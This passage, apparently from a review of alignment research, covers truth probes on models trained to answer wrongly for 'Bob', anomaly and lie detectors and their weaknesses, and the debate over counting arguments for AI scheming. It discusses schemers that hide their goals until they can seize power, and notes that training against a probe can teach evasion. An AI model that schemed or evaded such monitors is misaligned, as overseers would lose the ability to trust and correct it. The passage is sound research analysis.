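Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose both scores have a variance of 1. If a direction tracks the topic of the question, the two scores rise and fall together. With a covariance of 0.8, for example, their difference has a variance of 0.4. If the direction tracks truth, one score is high when the other is low. With a covariance of −0.8, their difference has a variance of 3.6, so the method picks this direction.

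VINC also rewards directions that give paraphrases of a statement the same score. A later version, VINC-S, uses some labelled examples and rewards directions that separate the average true statement from the average false one. The method looks for the direction w, of length 1, that maximises

wᵀ(αV + βI + γN + σS)w

where V, I, N and S are matrices that measure variance, invariance to paraphrase, negative covariance and agreement with the labels, and the developer chooses their weights. The answer is the leading eigenvector of the combined matrix. A computer can calculate it directly, so the result does not depend on a random start as it does in CCS. The team also used LEACE to remove information about which version of a statement and which paraphrase the activations came from.

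The team tested VINC-S on models that EleutherAI had trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The best settings averaged 0.648 across all layers in the prompt format the team analysed most closely, compared with 0.63 for using the labels alone and 0.611 for the method from Burns and colleagues. Rewarding negative covariance, the property with the clearest connection to logic, made results worse. Rewarding variance helped, although the team had suspected it would be useless because it had no good justification.

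EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful", because it had not shown that any method generalised predictably better. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, since the new requirement does not separate the truth from Alice's opinion. Paraphrasing a statement leaves both unchanged, and negating it reverses both.

### Models that are wrong for Bob

The models used in that test came from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), on which Belrose was the senior author. The researchers wanted models whose outputs were wrong in a known way, to check whether probes still found the truth. They made twelve sets of questions and trained eight language models on each, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained "Alice" and the answer given by a plausible but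 faulty rule when it contained "Bob".

The table gives some of these rules. The last column shows how much of the difference between Alice's and Bob's performance the best probe recovered on hard questions.

| Question | What Bob's answer depends on | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Whether the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | 81% |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Whether it is in the Eastern hemisphere | 92% |
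| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" | 86% |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words | 92% |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage | 40% |

The team trained seven kinds of linear probe on each layer, including CCS. In the most demanding test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest 25% of questions and then had to find the truth on Bob's hardest 25%. Sums counted as harder when the smaller of the two numbers was larger, and city questions when the city had fewer people. This imitates the situation that motivates ELK, in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to the hard ones where its output may be false.

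On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also what the model is about to output, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. Which one it learned depended on the layer. Early layers contained little useful information. When the name changed to Bob, probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while those on late layers sometimes gave Bob's wrong answer. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's AUROC on ordinary test questions was at least 95% as far above chance (0.5) as at the best layer. If the best layer scored 0.95, they would use the first layer to reach about 0.93.

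They measured success as

share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, ordinary logistic regression on pairs of "true" and "false" versions of each question, scored 0.79, which is 75% of the way from floor to ceiling. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89% of the gap.

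Very little of the remaining loss occurred because the model no longer represented the truth. A linear probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts reached 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice, but probes trained on easy questions from Alice did not recover all of this information.

Methods without labels did worse. CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions. The main attraction of such a method is that it can also learn from questions nobody can answer, but CCS recovered only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. One advantage of CCS was that it rarely learned to copy the model's output. Mallen and colleagues suggested looking for a method that shared this advantage but also used labels.

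### Looking for abnormal reasons

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed detecting when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, a less ambitious goal than building a probe that finds the right answer. For example, a model ordinarily predicts that a camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If it makes the same prediction because a thief will tamper with the camera, a detector could flag the anomaly without any information about thieves. ARC hoped that this might also catch deceptive alignment, since a model that stops behaving well would be producing its answers for a new reason.

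Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version. They took the truth probes' scores at every layer, worked out how those scores varied together on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new set of scores x was from the usual pattern:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average of the normal scores and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose there are only two layers, one middle and one late, whose scores normally have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both layers score a statement at 2, the distance is about 2.1. If the middle layer scores it at 2 and the late layer at −2, the distance is about 8.9, although neither score is unusual by itself. One would expect this disagreement if middle layers hold the truth and late layers prepare Bob's answer. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

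That figure was probably too flattering. All the normal prompts contained "Alice", so a detector could do well by flagging any prompt with a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fixed this by using sixteen names for characters who answer correctly and sixteen for characters who make errors. They fitted the detectors on some of the names and tested them on others. With one exception, detection got worse or failed to improve, and on several tasks it got much worse. (The leak does not affect the truth probes, because the name was the same in all of their training prompts and revealed nothing about which statements were true.)

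The new study tested many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors used activations directly, and others used how much the answer would change if parts of the network were switched off. The table gives AUROC for the average detector and the best one on some of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
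| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentence inference | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Review sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection worked well on all the arithmetic tasks but poorly on many of the others, especially in Llama. Some of these failures have explanations other than weak detectors. Llama had not really learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the hemisphere and inference questions, so there was little to detect. The population questions were flawed because the right answer was "yes" for all of the trusted examples and for none of the correctly answered test examples. Review sentiment is the most worrying case because the models clearly behaved differently for the two groups of names, yet the average detector was no better than chance.

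Trying more detectors did not help much, because those that used activations nearly always did poorly on the same tasks. A probe for common misconceptions, modelled on one that had detected Anthropic's "sleeper agents", averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. The best of the detectors fitted only on trusted examples averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama.

An AUROC of 0.85 is less useful when abnormal outputs are rare. If the scores of normal and abnormal outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC that raises false alarms on 1% of normal outputs will catch about 20% of abnormal ones. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are abnormal, it would catch about 20 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. This broadly fits the researchers' view that such detectors may help when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

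### Errors on cue and deception

Quirky models are good evidence that a model's output can be wrong while its activations still contain the right answer, but they are much weaker evidence about deception. Johnston and colleagues describe what they trained as "faulty heuristics rather than intentional deception".

In some of the original tasks, a model that gives Bob's answer is answering the question correctly. The hemisphere prompt, for example, asks whether Bob thinks a given city is in the Northern hemisphere, so a model that has learned Bob's mistaken rule is correct when it reports what he would think. The probe's success shows that the activations hold both Bob's opinion and the fact about the city, but the model has not hidden that fact, since the prompt did not ask for it.

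The hemisphere task is a better test than the addition task of whether a model still represents the true answer when it gives a wrong one. In the addition task, the model reads the whole sum before it reaches the name, and it needs the true sum to apply Bob's rule. In the hemisphere task, the name comes before the city, and the model needs only the longitude to apply Bob's rule. The best probe still recovered 92% there, so a model can evidently represent the truth even when its wrong answer doesn't depend on it.

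Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this might not carry over to a schemer. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by reflex, while a poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the other players will think, and would act differently if that belief changed. Smith and colleagues compare the opossum to a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users with a certain name. The model has probably learned to respond to a cue, and need not be trying to make anyone believe anything. Reflexive and belief-based deception might have little in common internally, so a detector could work perfectly on one and miss the other.

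A schemer might be easier to read in one respect, because it would have to keep track of the truth to know what to conceal. But Bob's errors came from brief training added to a finished model, and the team usually adjusted only a small set of extra weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the share that the best probe recovered on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%. The drop is small, but it suggests that how a model comes to give false answers affects how easily a probe can find the true ones. Training a model against a probe can also teach it to evade the probe while continuing the bad behaviour.

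Testing a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not have them. Most experiments put the model in a story that encourages lying, such as one in which it plays a secret service agent questioned by the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that prompt with stage directions, as if writing fiction. When asked who would send such prompts, it often guessed AI safety researchers. In other cases, a prompt seems to change what a model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

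Smith and colleagues argue that fine-tuning does not solve the problem, because researchers still have to find out whether the model believes what they tried to teach it. Written reasoning can provide clear labels when a model states its intention to deceive, but a detector tested only on such cases might miss deception that the model does not write down. They say that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones.

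### How well truth probes carry over

Researchers can at least check whether a probe trained on one kind of falsehood detects another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to detect lies that four large language models had been instructed to tell. Access to the models' internals improved detection. The detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 examples and one layer of activations, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no activations. With full access and the most data, they reached 0.99.

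The same detectors averaged 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. They were close to chance at spotting a model that picks a wrong answer because the user has said they want to cause harm. More training data usually made this transfer slightly worse, and access to more layers did the same for some kinds of lie. This is probably because the extra information let the detectors learn more about their training setting, where a system prompt had told the model to lie.

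*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), identified some of what probes learn to detect instead of truth. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared the activations for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with those for "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would score "[11]" higher. A second test made the false answer the more likely one, and a third gave the model a character who privately believed the false answer. Each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one test.

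Many of the probes also failed when models played characters such as flat-earthers, especially when the true and false answers followed the same character description. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the detector. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model playing a part is deceiving anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count its false statements as lies because they contradict what the model says in its usual role, and because a user would get the same misinformation either way. Their own probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three tests and best separated true from false answers given in character. This is a good sign that careful training data can fix known faults, but the tests cover only the confusions the researchers thought to include.

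The choice of layer can cause a more basic error. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. But when "not" was added to the same kind of statement, probes between layers 4 and 10 had an AUROC of about zero, meaning they consistently took true for false. Probes on middle layers did not have this problem. Mallen and colleagues' rule of picking the earliest layer that does well on familiar questions could select one of the layers where the probe gets negations backwards.

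One response is to give up on a universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in how well they worked. The best single probe improved on the baseline by 0.032 AUROC, while picking the best probe for each type of deception improved on it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because the probes were picked with hindsight, but probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception also often beat the baseline on artificial data. This approach is practical for an organisation that knows which kind of deception it is worried about.

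A general signal for truth may still exist. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each of five kinds of statement, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. The probes did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. They did equally badly on a test that asked the model to speak as a dishonest person and counted true statements as lies, but a probe that tracks plain truth should fail that test.

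Chat training may have made sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on these lies in the original version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in the version trained to be a chat assistant. Developers who change a model after building a probe for it therefore need to retest the probe.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement and lie together, it did well on every kind, so the activations do contain a shared direction. The model may make little use of it, since pushing the activations along that direction slightly reduced the model's confidence in correct answers, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth increased that confidence. Finding the shared direction also required labelled examples of every kind of lie in the test, and researchers have no trustworthy examples of strategic deception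 to include.

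## The critique of counting arguments for scheming, February 2024

As long as nobody can reliably detect a schemer, the probability that a well-behaved model is one depends mostly on how often training produces schemers. In November 2023, Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy released *Scheming AIs*, a long report on this question, and estimated the probability of scheming at about 25% for a certain kind of advanced AI. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put it at 0.1% or less for future AI systems. They argued that nearly every reason for taking scheming seriously depends on a mistake about probability.

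### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Carlsmith compares four kinds of model that could all earn high rewards. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which training rewards the results of its actions. One kind of model wants gold coins. Another wants something that always went along with coins in training, such as round gold objects. A third wants the reward itself. The fourth, a schemer, wants something beyond the episode, such as to make as many paperclips as possible over all of time. It collects coins because doing well in training is a way to gain power later.

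The strict counting argument compares how many goals each kind of model could have:

1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high rewards.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals and still earn them.
3. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers earn high rewards.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise holds only if scheming is a good strategy for most long-term goals, and Carlsmith had doubts about that. For example, training might keep changing a model's goals even while it behaved well, in which case good behaviour would not protect those goals.

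He also doubted the step from the third premise to the conclusion. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he ate. Training could likewise favour one whole kind of model. Carlsmith supposed that there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each goal that was not schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent could rule out half the remaining goals, 100 extra steps would overcome that ratio, and a large training run might have more than a million steps.

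Carlsmith therefore put more weight on what he called the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high rewards, so without further reason to think training won't select one, the possibility deserves "substantive weight". The number of goals matters here only because it makes the hypothesis worth considering. A model might also behave well because it wants its developers to get raises, but that requires one odd goal, so Carlsmith would not worry about it without a specific reason. He called the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and said that most of the other arguments for scheming rely on some version of counting.

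Carlsmith's 25% estimate for scheming applies to a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands that it is in training, and has learned from varied, long real-world tasks. He said the number came from his gut. Models that aren't schemers in his sense can also be dangerous. A model that wants only reward might be, for example. Belrose and Pope, however, describe the motives of non-schemers as benign by definition.

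### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope begin with a parody of the counting argument. A network overfits when it answers its training examples correctly but fails on new ones. In the parody, more possible networks overfit than generalise, because a network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, while an overfitting network can do almost anything with them. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a network that overfits.

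Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function here is a complete table that assigns one of those sums to each pair, so there are

19,999^100,000,000

possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Training on 992 problems fixes 992 entries and leaves 99,999,008 free. All but a tiny share of the tables that fit the training data are useless for addition, because a table chosen at random gets each new problem right with a probability of 1 in 19,999.

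Belrose and Pope tried to calculate the share of these tables that get more than half of the new problems right, but it was too small for standard high-precision software. Logarithms give a rough answer:

(2/√19,999)^99,999,008 ≈ 1 in 10^185,000,000

Networks trained to add do generalise, which nobody would see if training picked evenly among the functions that fit the data. Wider networks also usually do better on new data when developers adjust the training settings to suit the width, whereas the parody implies that they should do worse because they can compute more functions.

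Tom Goldstein and colleagues had already shown on a different task, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), that networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to represent them can't explain why training misses them. They changed the loss so that it also rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but less than 53% accurate on test data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training fitted the training data perfectly and reached 98.5% on the test data. The bad networks were often close to the good one in the space of possible weights, but ordinary training did not reach them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reported that the bad solutions take up less volume in that space, which may be why.

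The parody shows that an argument of this form can have true premises and a false conclusion. It relies on the empirical fact that networks generalise, for which the evidence is overwhelming. This defeats the strict argument as Carlsmith stated it. It doesn't show that training avoids schemers, because a schemer trained to add would also get new sums right, as long as it was still trying to please its trainers.

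After reading a draft, Carlsmith had told Belrose and Pope that he found the hazy argument more compelling, so they wrote a parody of that one too. In the parody, overfitting should get substantive weight because there seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training. Many researchers once found this reasoning appealing, and experiments proved them wrong. This objection is weaker than the first parody, because a possibility can deserve substantive weight and still turn out to be false.

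### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, describes the usual counting argument as a draw from a space that holds many more Xs than Ys. This reasoning is sound for a lottery because the organisers give every ticket the same chance. Belrose and Pope make the same point about coins and dice, which people design to behave as the principle predicts. The principle fails even for a die if we apply it to the angles at which the die could come to rest, since dice almost never land on a corner.

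The principle of indifference also contradicts itself. In a footnote, Belrose and Pope mention the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. If we know nothing else about the factory, what is the probability that the next cube has a side shorter than half a metre?

- If every side length is equally likely, it is 1/2.
- If every face area is equally likely, it is 1/4, because a side of 1/2 gives an area of 1/4.
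- If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8, because a side of 1/2 gives a volume of 1/8.

The three answers concern the same cubes and assume the same ignorance. Only the choice of what to spread the probability over has changed.

The same thing happens with AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 997 possible goals lead to scheming and that Carlsmith's other three kinds of model have one goal each.

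| What counts as one possibility | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| Scheming or not scheming | 1/2 |
| Each of the four kinds of model | 1/4 |
| Each of the 1,000 goals | 997/1,000 |

As a matter of logic, choosing between these rows takes knowledge of how training works, which counting goals cannot provide. Whether any narrower version of the principle survives is a philosophical question. Belrose and Pope think none does, and they quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who wrote that rejecting the principle is probably the dominant response to such paradoxes.

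Huemer himself proposes restricting the principle to the variable that explains the others. If the factory's machine sets the length of the side, and the area and volume follow from that, the answer is 1/2. Applied to AI, this restriction could defend the strict argument against the parody. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, it makes sense to count goals but not functions, which only describe behaviour.

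### Goal slots, hospital plans and frogs

To block this way out, Belrose and Pope argue against what they call goal realism, the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour. They defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that talk of its goals summarises the resulting behaviour. Belrose later called this "an argument in the alternative", meaning that it matters only to someone who still accepts some form of the indifference principle.

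The critique illustrates goal realism with a passage in which Carlsmith describes how other people talk about schemers. They picture a model as having a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", so that changing the goal in the slot redirects the whole engine. Carlsmith did not endorse this picture. He was sceptical that people are built this way, and thought it quite likely that an AI's goals would be tangled up with its habits and abilities.

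Belrose and Pope's empirical argument is that a goal slot is inefficient. An engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one, and could not take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained modules. Carlsmith gives the similar example of a bond trader who does better with rules of thumb than by reasoning through every trade, though the same rules would fail in another market. He adds that explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal is more useful when tasks are varied. The inefficiency of a flexible engine is therefore evidence against goal slots mainly in AIs that do a narrow range of work, unlike the AIs in his report.

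Belrose and Pope next argue that even an explicit inner goal may not become the goal of the whole system. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N surgical plans, has a classifier estimate how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the language model proposes blackmailing the hospital's managers once in a billion plans, a search through 1,000 plans has at most a one-in-a-million chance of including such a proposal. A much larger N would turn up blackmail plans, but Belrose and Pope do not expect them to get the lowest estimate. Because the classifier learned from past medical plans, the plan it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit would probably be something odd, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

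This example shows that a system's overall behaviour can differ from what its inner score would suggest. But it depends on the classifier judging plans by their resemblance to past ones. A system that could predict each plan's effects might well find that blackmail prevents lawsuits, and how future AIs will judge their plans is an empirical question.

Belrose and Pope's last argument against goal realism responds to an example that the philosopher Jerry Fodor used to attack the theory of natural selection. In a pond where nearly every small black dot is a fly, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch the same number of flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reply that Fodor was wrong to assume that a frog has an exact inner target at all. They think people who worry that training will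 instil a substitute for the intended goal make the same mistake. In their view, evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet.

This may be correct about what frogs want, but how they behave is a separate question. A frog would presumably snap at black pellets flicked past it, whether or not there is any fact about its true target. For an AI, the equivalent of the pellets is a real opportunity to seize power, which training may never have included. Belrose and Pope themselves say that two agents with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. A reductionist can therefore describe a schemer as a system that behaves well until it has such an opportunity and then stops, and can ask how likely training is to produce that kind of system.

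Belrose told Matthew Barnett, a commenter, that she and Pope did not mean to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. But if they are right about goal slots, a probe could not read a model's goal from any single place. It could still detect what the model represents about the world. The tuned lens and the truth probes were meant only to do that, so Belrose's methods are compatible with her view of goals.

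### Predicting goals from training data

Belrose and Pope count it as an advantage of reductionism that it makes an AI's goals easy to predict. They say that gradient descent shapes virtually all AIs to imitate some set of examples. If the examples show people pursuing some goal, the AI will behave as if it had a similar one. They extend this to reinforcement learning, which often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal result is

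new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the old probability as the prior and the reward as evidence.

The examples predict the result less well as β gets smaller. Suppose a model takes some shortcut in 0.1% of cases, and the shortcut earns one more unit of reward than the usual behaviour. Training raises that rate to about 0.27% with β = 1, and to 96% with β = 0.1. The mathematics is correct, but it supports Belrose and Pope's conclusion only when the reward is weak compared with the penalty. When the reward is strong, developers need to know which behaviours earn more reward, as well as what the examples show, to predict what a model will do.

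### Simplicity and inductive bias

Carlsmith also discusses Hubinger's argument that training might favour schemers because they can have simpler goals than non-schemers. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. It could mean having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions. In the most efficient such language,

length in bits = −log₂(probability)

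so a hypothesis with a probability of 1/1,024 has a description 10 bits long. Calling a hypothesis simple in this sense only repeats that it is likely. This is a point of logic, and a good one, but it does not apply to other meanings, such as needing few of the network's weights.

In another parody, they argue that training should prefer an overfitting network that gives the same answer to every new input, because this is simpler than answering correctly. Carlsmith doubted that it is simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different rule.

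Carlsmith himself had given the simplicity argument little weight. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million weights, a millionth of the total. A schemer with a simpler goal would save less than that, because it still has to understand what its trainers want. It also has to do extra reasoning. If deciding to play along takes 10 of the 10,000 steps the model can perform on each input, it uses 0.1% of the model's computation, more than a thousand times the share of weights saved. Carlsmith concluded that schemers probably lose more from the extra reasoning than they gain from simpler goals, though both effects might be too small to matter.

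Belrose and Pope go further and say that the evidence on inductive bias points against scheming. They give four reasons very briefly and promise to discuss the subject in more detail later:

- Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need.
- Networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.
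- No plausible account of inductive bias favours scheming. Belrose and Pope trace the idea to speculation about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer could run.
- The parts of the brain that are most like neural networks don't scheme. The language area, for instance, is not pretending to process language in pursuit of some hidden aim.

All four claims are empirical, and they are the essay's only direct evidence that scheming is unlikely. The first repeats Pope's earlier argument about short circuits, which is weaker for models that reason in writing before they answer. The second describes a tendency that training can overcome, since language models learn to reverse an answer when someone adds "not" to a question. The brain comparison is the weakest, because people do scheme, and the language area helps them. Only experiments can show how strong these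 biases are in large models.

### From a bad argument to a low probability

Belrose and Pope conclude that spontaneous scheming should get "very low credence", perhaps 0.1% or less. The figure excludes AIs that someone deliberately trains to scheme. Pope later confirmed that he meant any spontaneous scheming, not only the kind that ends the world.

The 0.1% estimate does not follow from the critique of counting. Rejecting a bad argument for a claim removes a reason to believe it, but the claim's probability then depends on the other evidence. Carlsmith's 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. Moving from 25% to 0.1% would take evidence 333 times as likely if training does not produce a schemer as if it does. If that came from three equally strong, independent pieces of evidence, each would have to favour no scheming by about 7 to 1. The four claims about inductive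 bias are too brief to provide evidence that strong, and the first two overlap.

Carlsmith's estimate also assumes an AI that coherently pursues goals and understands its situation, while Belrose and Pope's covers future AIs in general. They doubt that future AIs will have goals in the sense his argument needs. Someone who shared that doubt could accept his 25% and still give a much lower figure overall. Getting from 25% to 0.1% this way would require that no more than 1 in 250 future AIs meet his conditions, even if none of the others could scheme.

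*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which appeared a week after the essay and quotes a draft of it at length, suggests another way to justify a very low figure. It argues that no good evidence or argument ever singled out deceptive alignment as a hypothesis worth asking about. An AI could conceivably do countless things, and most of them deserve almost no probability until some evidence or argument points to them. This works well against Carlsmith's example of an AI that wants its developers to get raises. Scheming is less arbitrary, because people often hide their motives when doing so benefits them, as Carlsmith's politicians and job candidates do. That is weak evidence about neural networks, but it is enough to make scheming worth asking about.

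### How the essay completes the white-box case

In 2023, Belrose and Pope argued that training can remove bad aims, but this left the problem of hidden aims that gradient descent puts no pressure on. The 2024 essay argues that training has no tendency to produce such aims, which would make the problem less important.

The two arguments combine as

P(finished model schemes) = P(scheming arises) × P(training fails to remove it)

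If scheming arose in 10% of training runs, training would have to remove it in 99% of those runs to reach Belrose and Pope's 0.1%. If it arose in only 0.1% of runs, training would not have to remove it at all. The 2024 claim is therefore strong enough to support their optimism about scheming without relying on white-box control.

Belrose connected the two arguments in her discussion with Barnett. He had said that AIs "as aligned as humans" would probably scheme often, as politicians do. She answered that future AIs would be much more aligned than people because developers will have "dramatically more control" over them. But the two arguments are not independent, because both assume that training favors solutions without a hidden plan, either when it first shapes a network or when it later reworks the network's circuits. Evidence against that assumption would weaken both.

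## Replies to the critique of counting arguments, 2024 to 2026

Belrose and Pope had shown that counting arguments about functions wrongly predict that networks will overfit. In a reply under their essay, Hubinger argued that they should have counted settings of a network's weights instead. Training adjusts the weights, and many settings can produce the same function, which is a complete table of the network's answers. He claimed that the same reasoning, applied to settings, correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

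### One network, counted two ways

Hubinger's example was a set of points on a straight line. A program could learn the line, or it could memorise the points and give arbitrary answers everywhere else. A program for the line is short and leaves most of the memory free, and every way of filling that memory with junk gives another program for the same line. There are therefore many ways to learn the line, although there seems to be only one, compared with a huge number of ways to memorise the points. Memorising takes more memory and leaves fewer ways to fill the rest.

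The same thing happens in a network with 20 weights, each either 0 or 1. Suppose 101 functions fit the training data. One generalises and needs particular values for 8 of the weights. The other 100 only memorise, and each needs particular values for 18 of the weights.

| Kind of function | Number of functions | Weights each one fixes | Settings for each | Settings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising | 1 | 8 | 2¹² = 4,096 | 4,096 |
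| Memorising | 100 | 18 | 2² = 4 | 400 |

Picking one of these functions at random gives about a 1% chance of getting the one that generalises, but picking at random from the settings that fit the data gives a 91% chance. The parody therefore fails against Hubinger's version of the argument.

Adding ten weights that no function needs to the network would multiply both totals by 1,024 and leave the odds unchanged, so a bigger network need not overfit more. In practice, bigger networks usually generalise better. Hubinger argued that this is because they can run simple rules that require too much computation for small networks.

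The same sum does not settle whether training produces schemers, because the result depends on which kind of model is simpler, in the sense of fixing fewer weights, and nobody knows that for a real network. If a schemer fixes 10 of the 20 weights and an honest model fixes 12, then 1,024 settings give a schemer and 256 give an honest model. If the schemer fixes 12 and the honest model 10, the counts are reversed.

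The number of possible goals can still matter. Hubinger granted, for the sake of the counting argument, that the simplest honest goal might be simpler than the simplest deceptive one. If there are N schemer goals and each fixes d more weights than the honest model does, then

odds of a schemer = N ÷ 2^d

Five schemer goals are enough to outweigh one honest model when d = 2, but it takes more than a thousand when d = 10, which is why the 100 memorising functions were not enough.

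### Programs or networks

Belrose doubted that Hubinger had been counting weights. In a talk on deceptive alignment, he had said there was essentially only one model with exactly the right values and several of other kinds, which sounded to her like a count of functions. Hubinger said the talk was an informal version of an argument about programs. Greenblatt supported him, saying that people who make such arguments usually talk about bits and complexity. A comment under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* also says that the people best known for counting arguments do not endorse counting functions.

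Hubinger and Belrose also disagreed about the mathematics. Hubinger had used the universal prior, which comes from feeding random bits to an idealised computer. The probability of getting a particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as a 20-bit one. Belrose objected that this builds in a strong preference for short programs and has little to do with neural networks. She also said she would be "shocked" if the simplicity that networks favour had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Hubinger answered that he had used the universal prior only to expose the mistake in the parody. For networks, he usually preferred priors that also limit a circuit's size or running time.

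Belrose proposed starting from the distribution that developers actually use to draw a network's initial weights. In the 20-weight example, if each weight starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, this gives exactly the numbers in the table. She would not call it a counting argument, because it does not assume that unknown possibilities are equally likely, but she allowed that the disagreement might be about words.

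### Carlsmith on restaurants and golf

Carlsmith replied on 28 February 2024, and his reply also appears under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Belrose and Pope's essay. He did not think overfitting refuted his hazy argument. He wrote that it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a "hefty" probability before anyone had the evidence, because someone who is uncertain will give real weight to some possibilities that turn out to be false.

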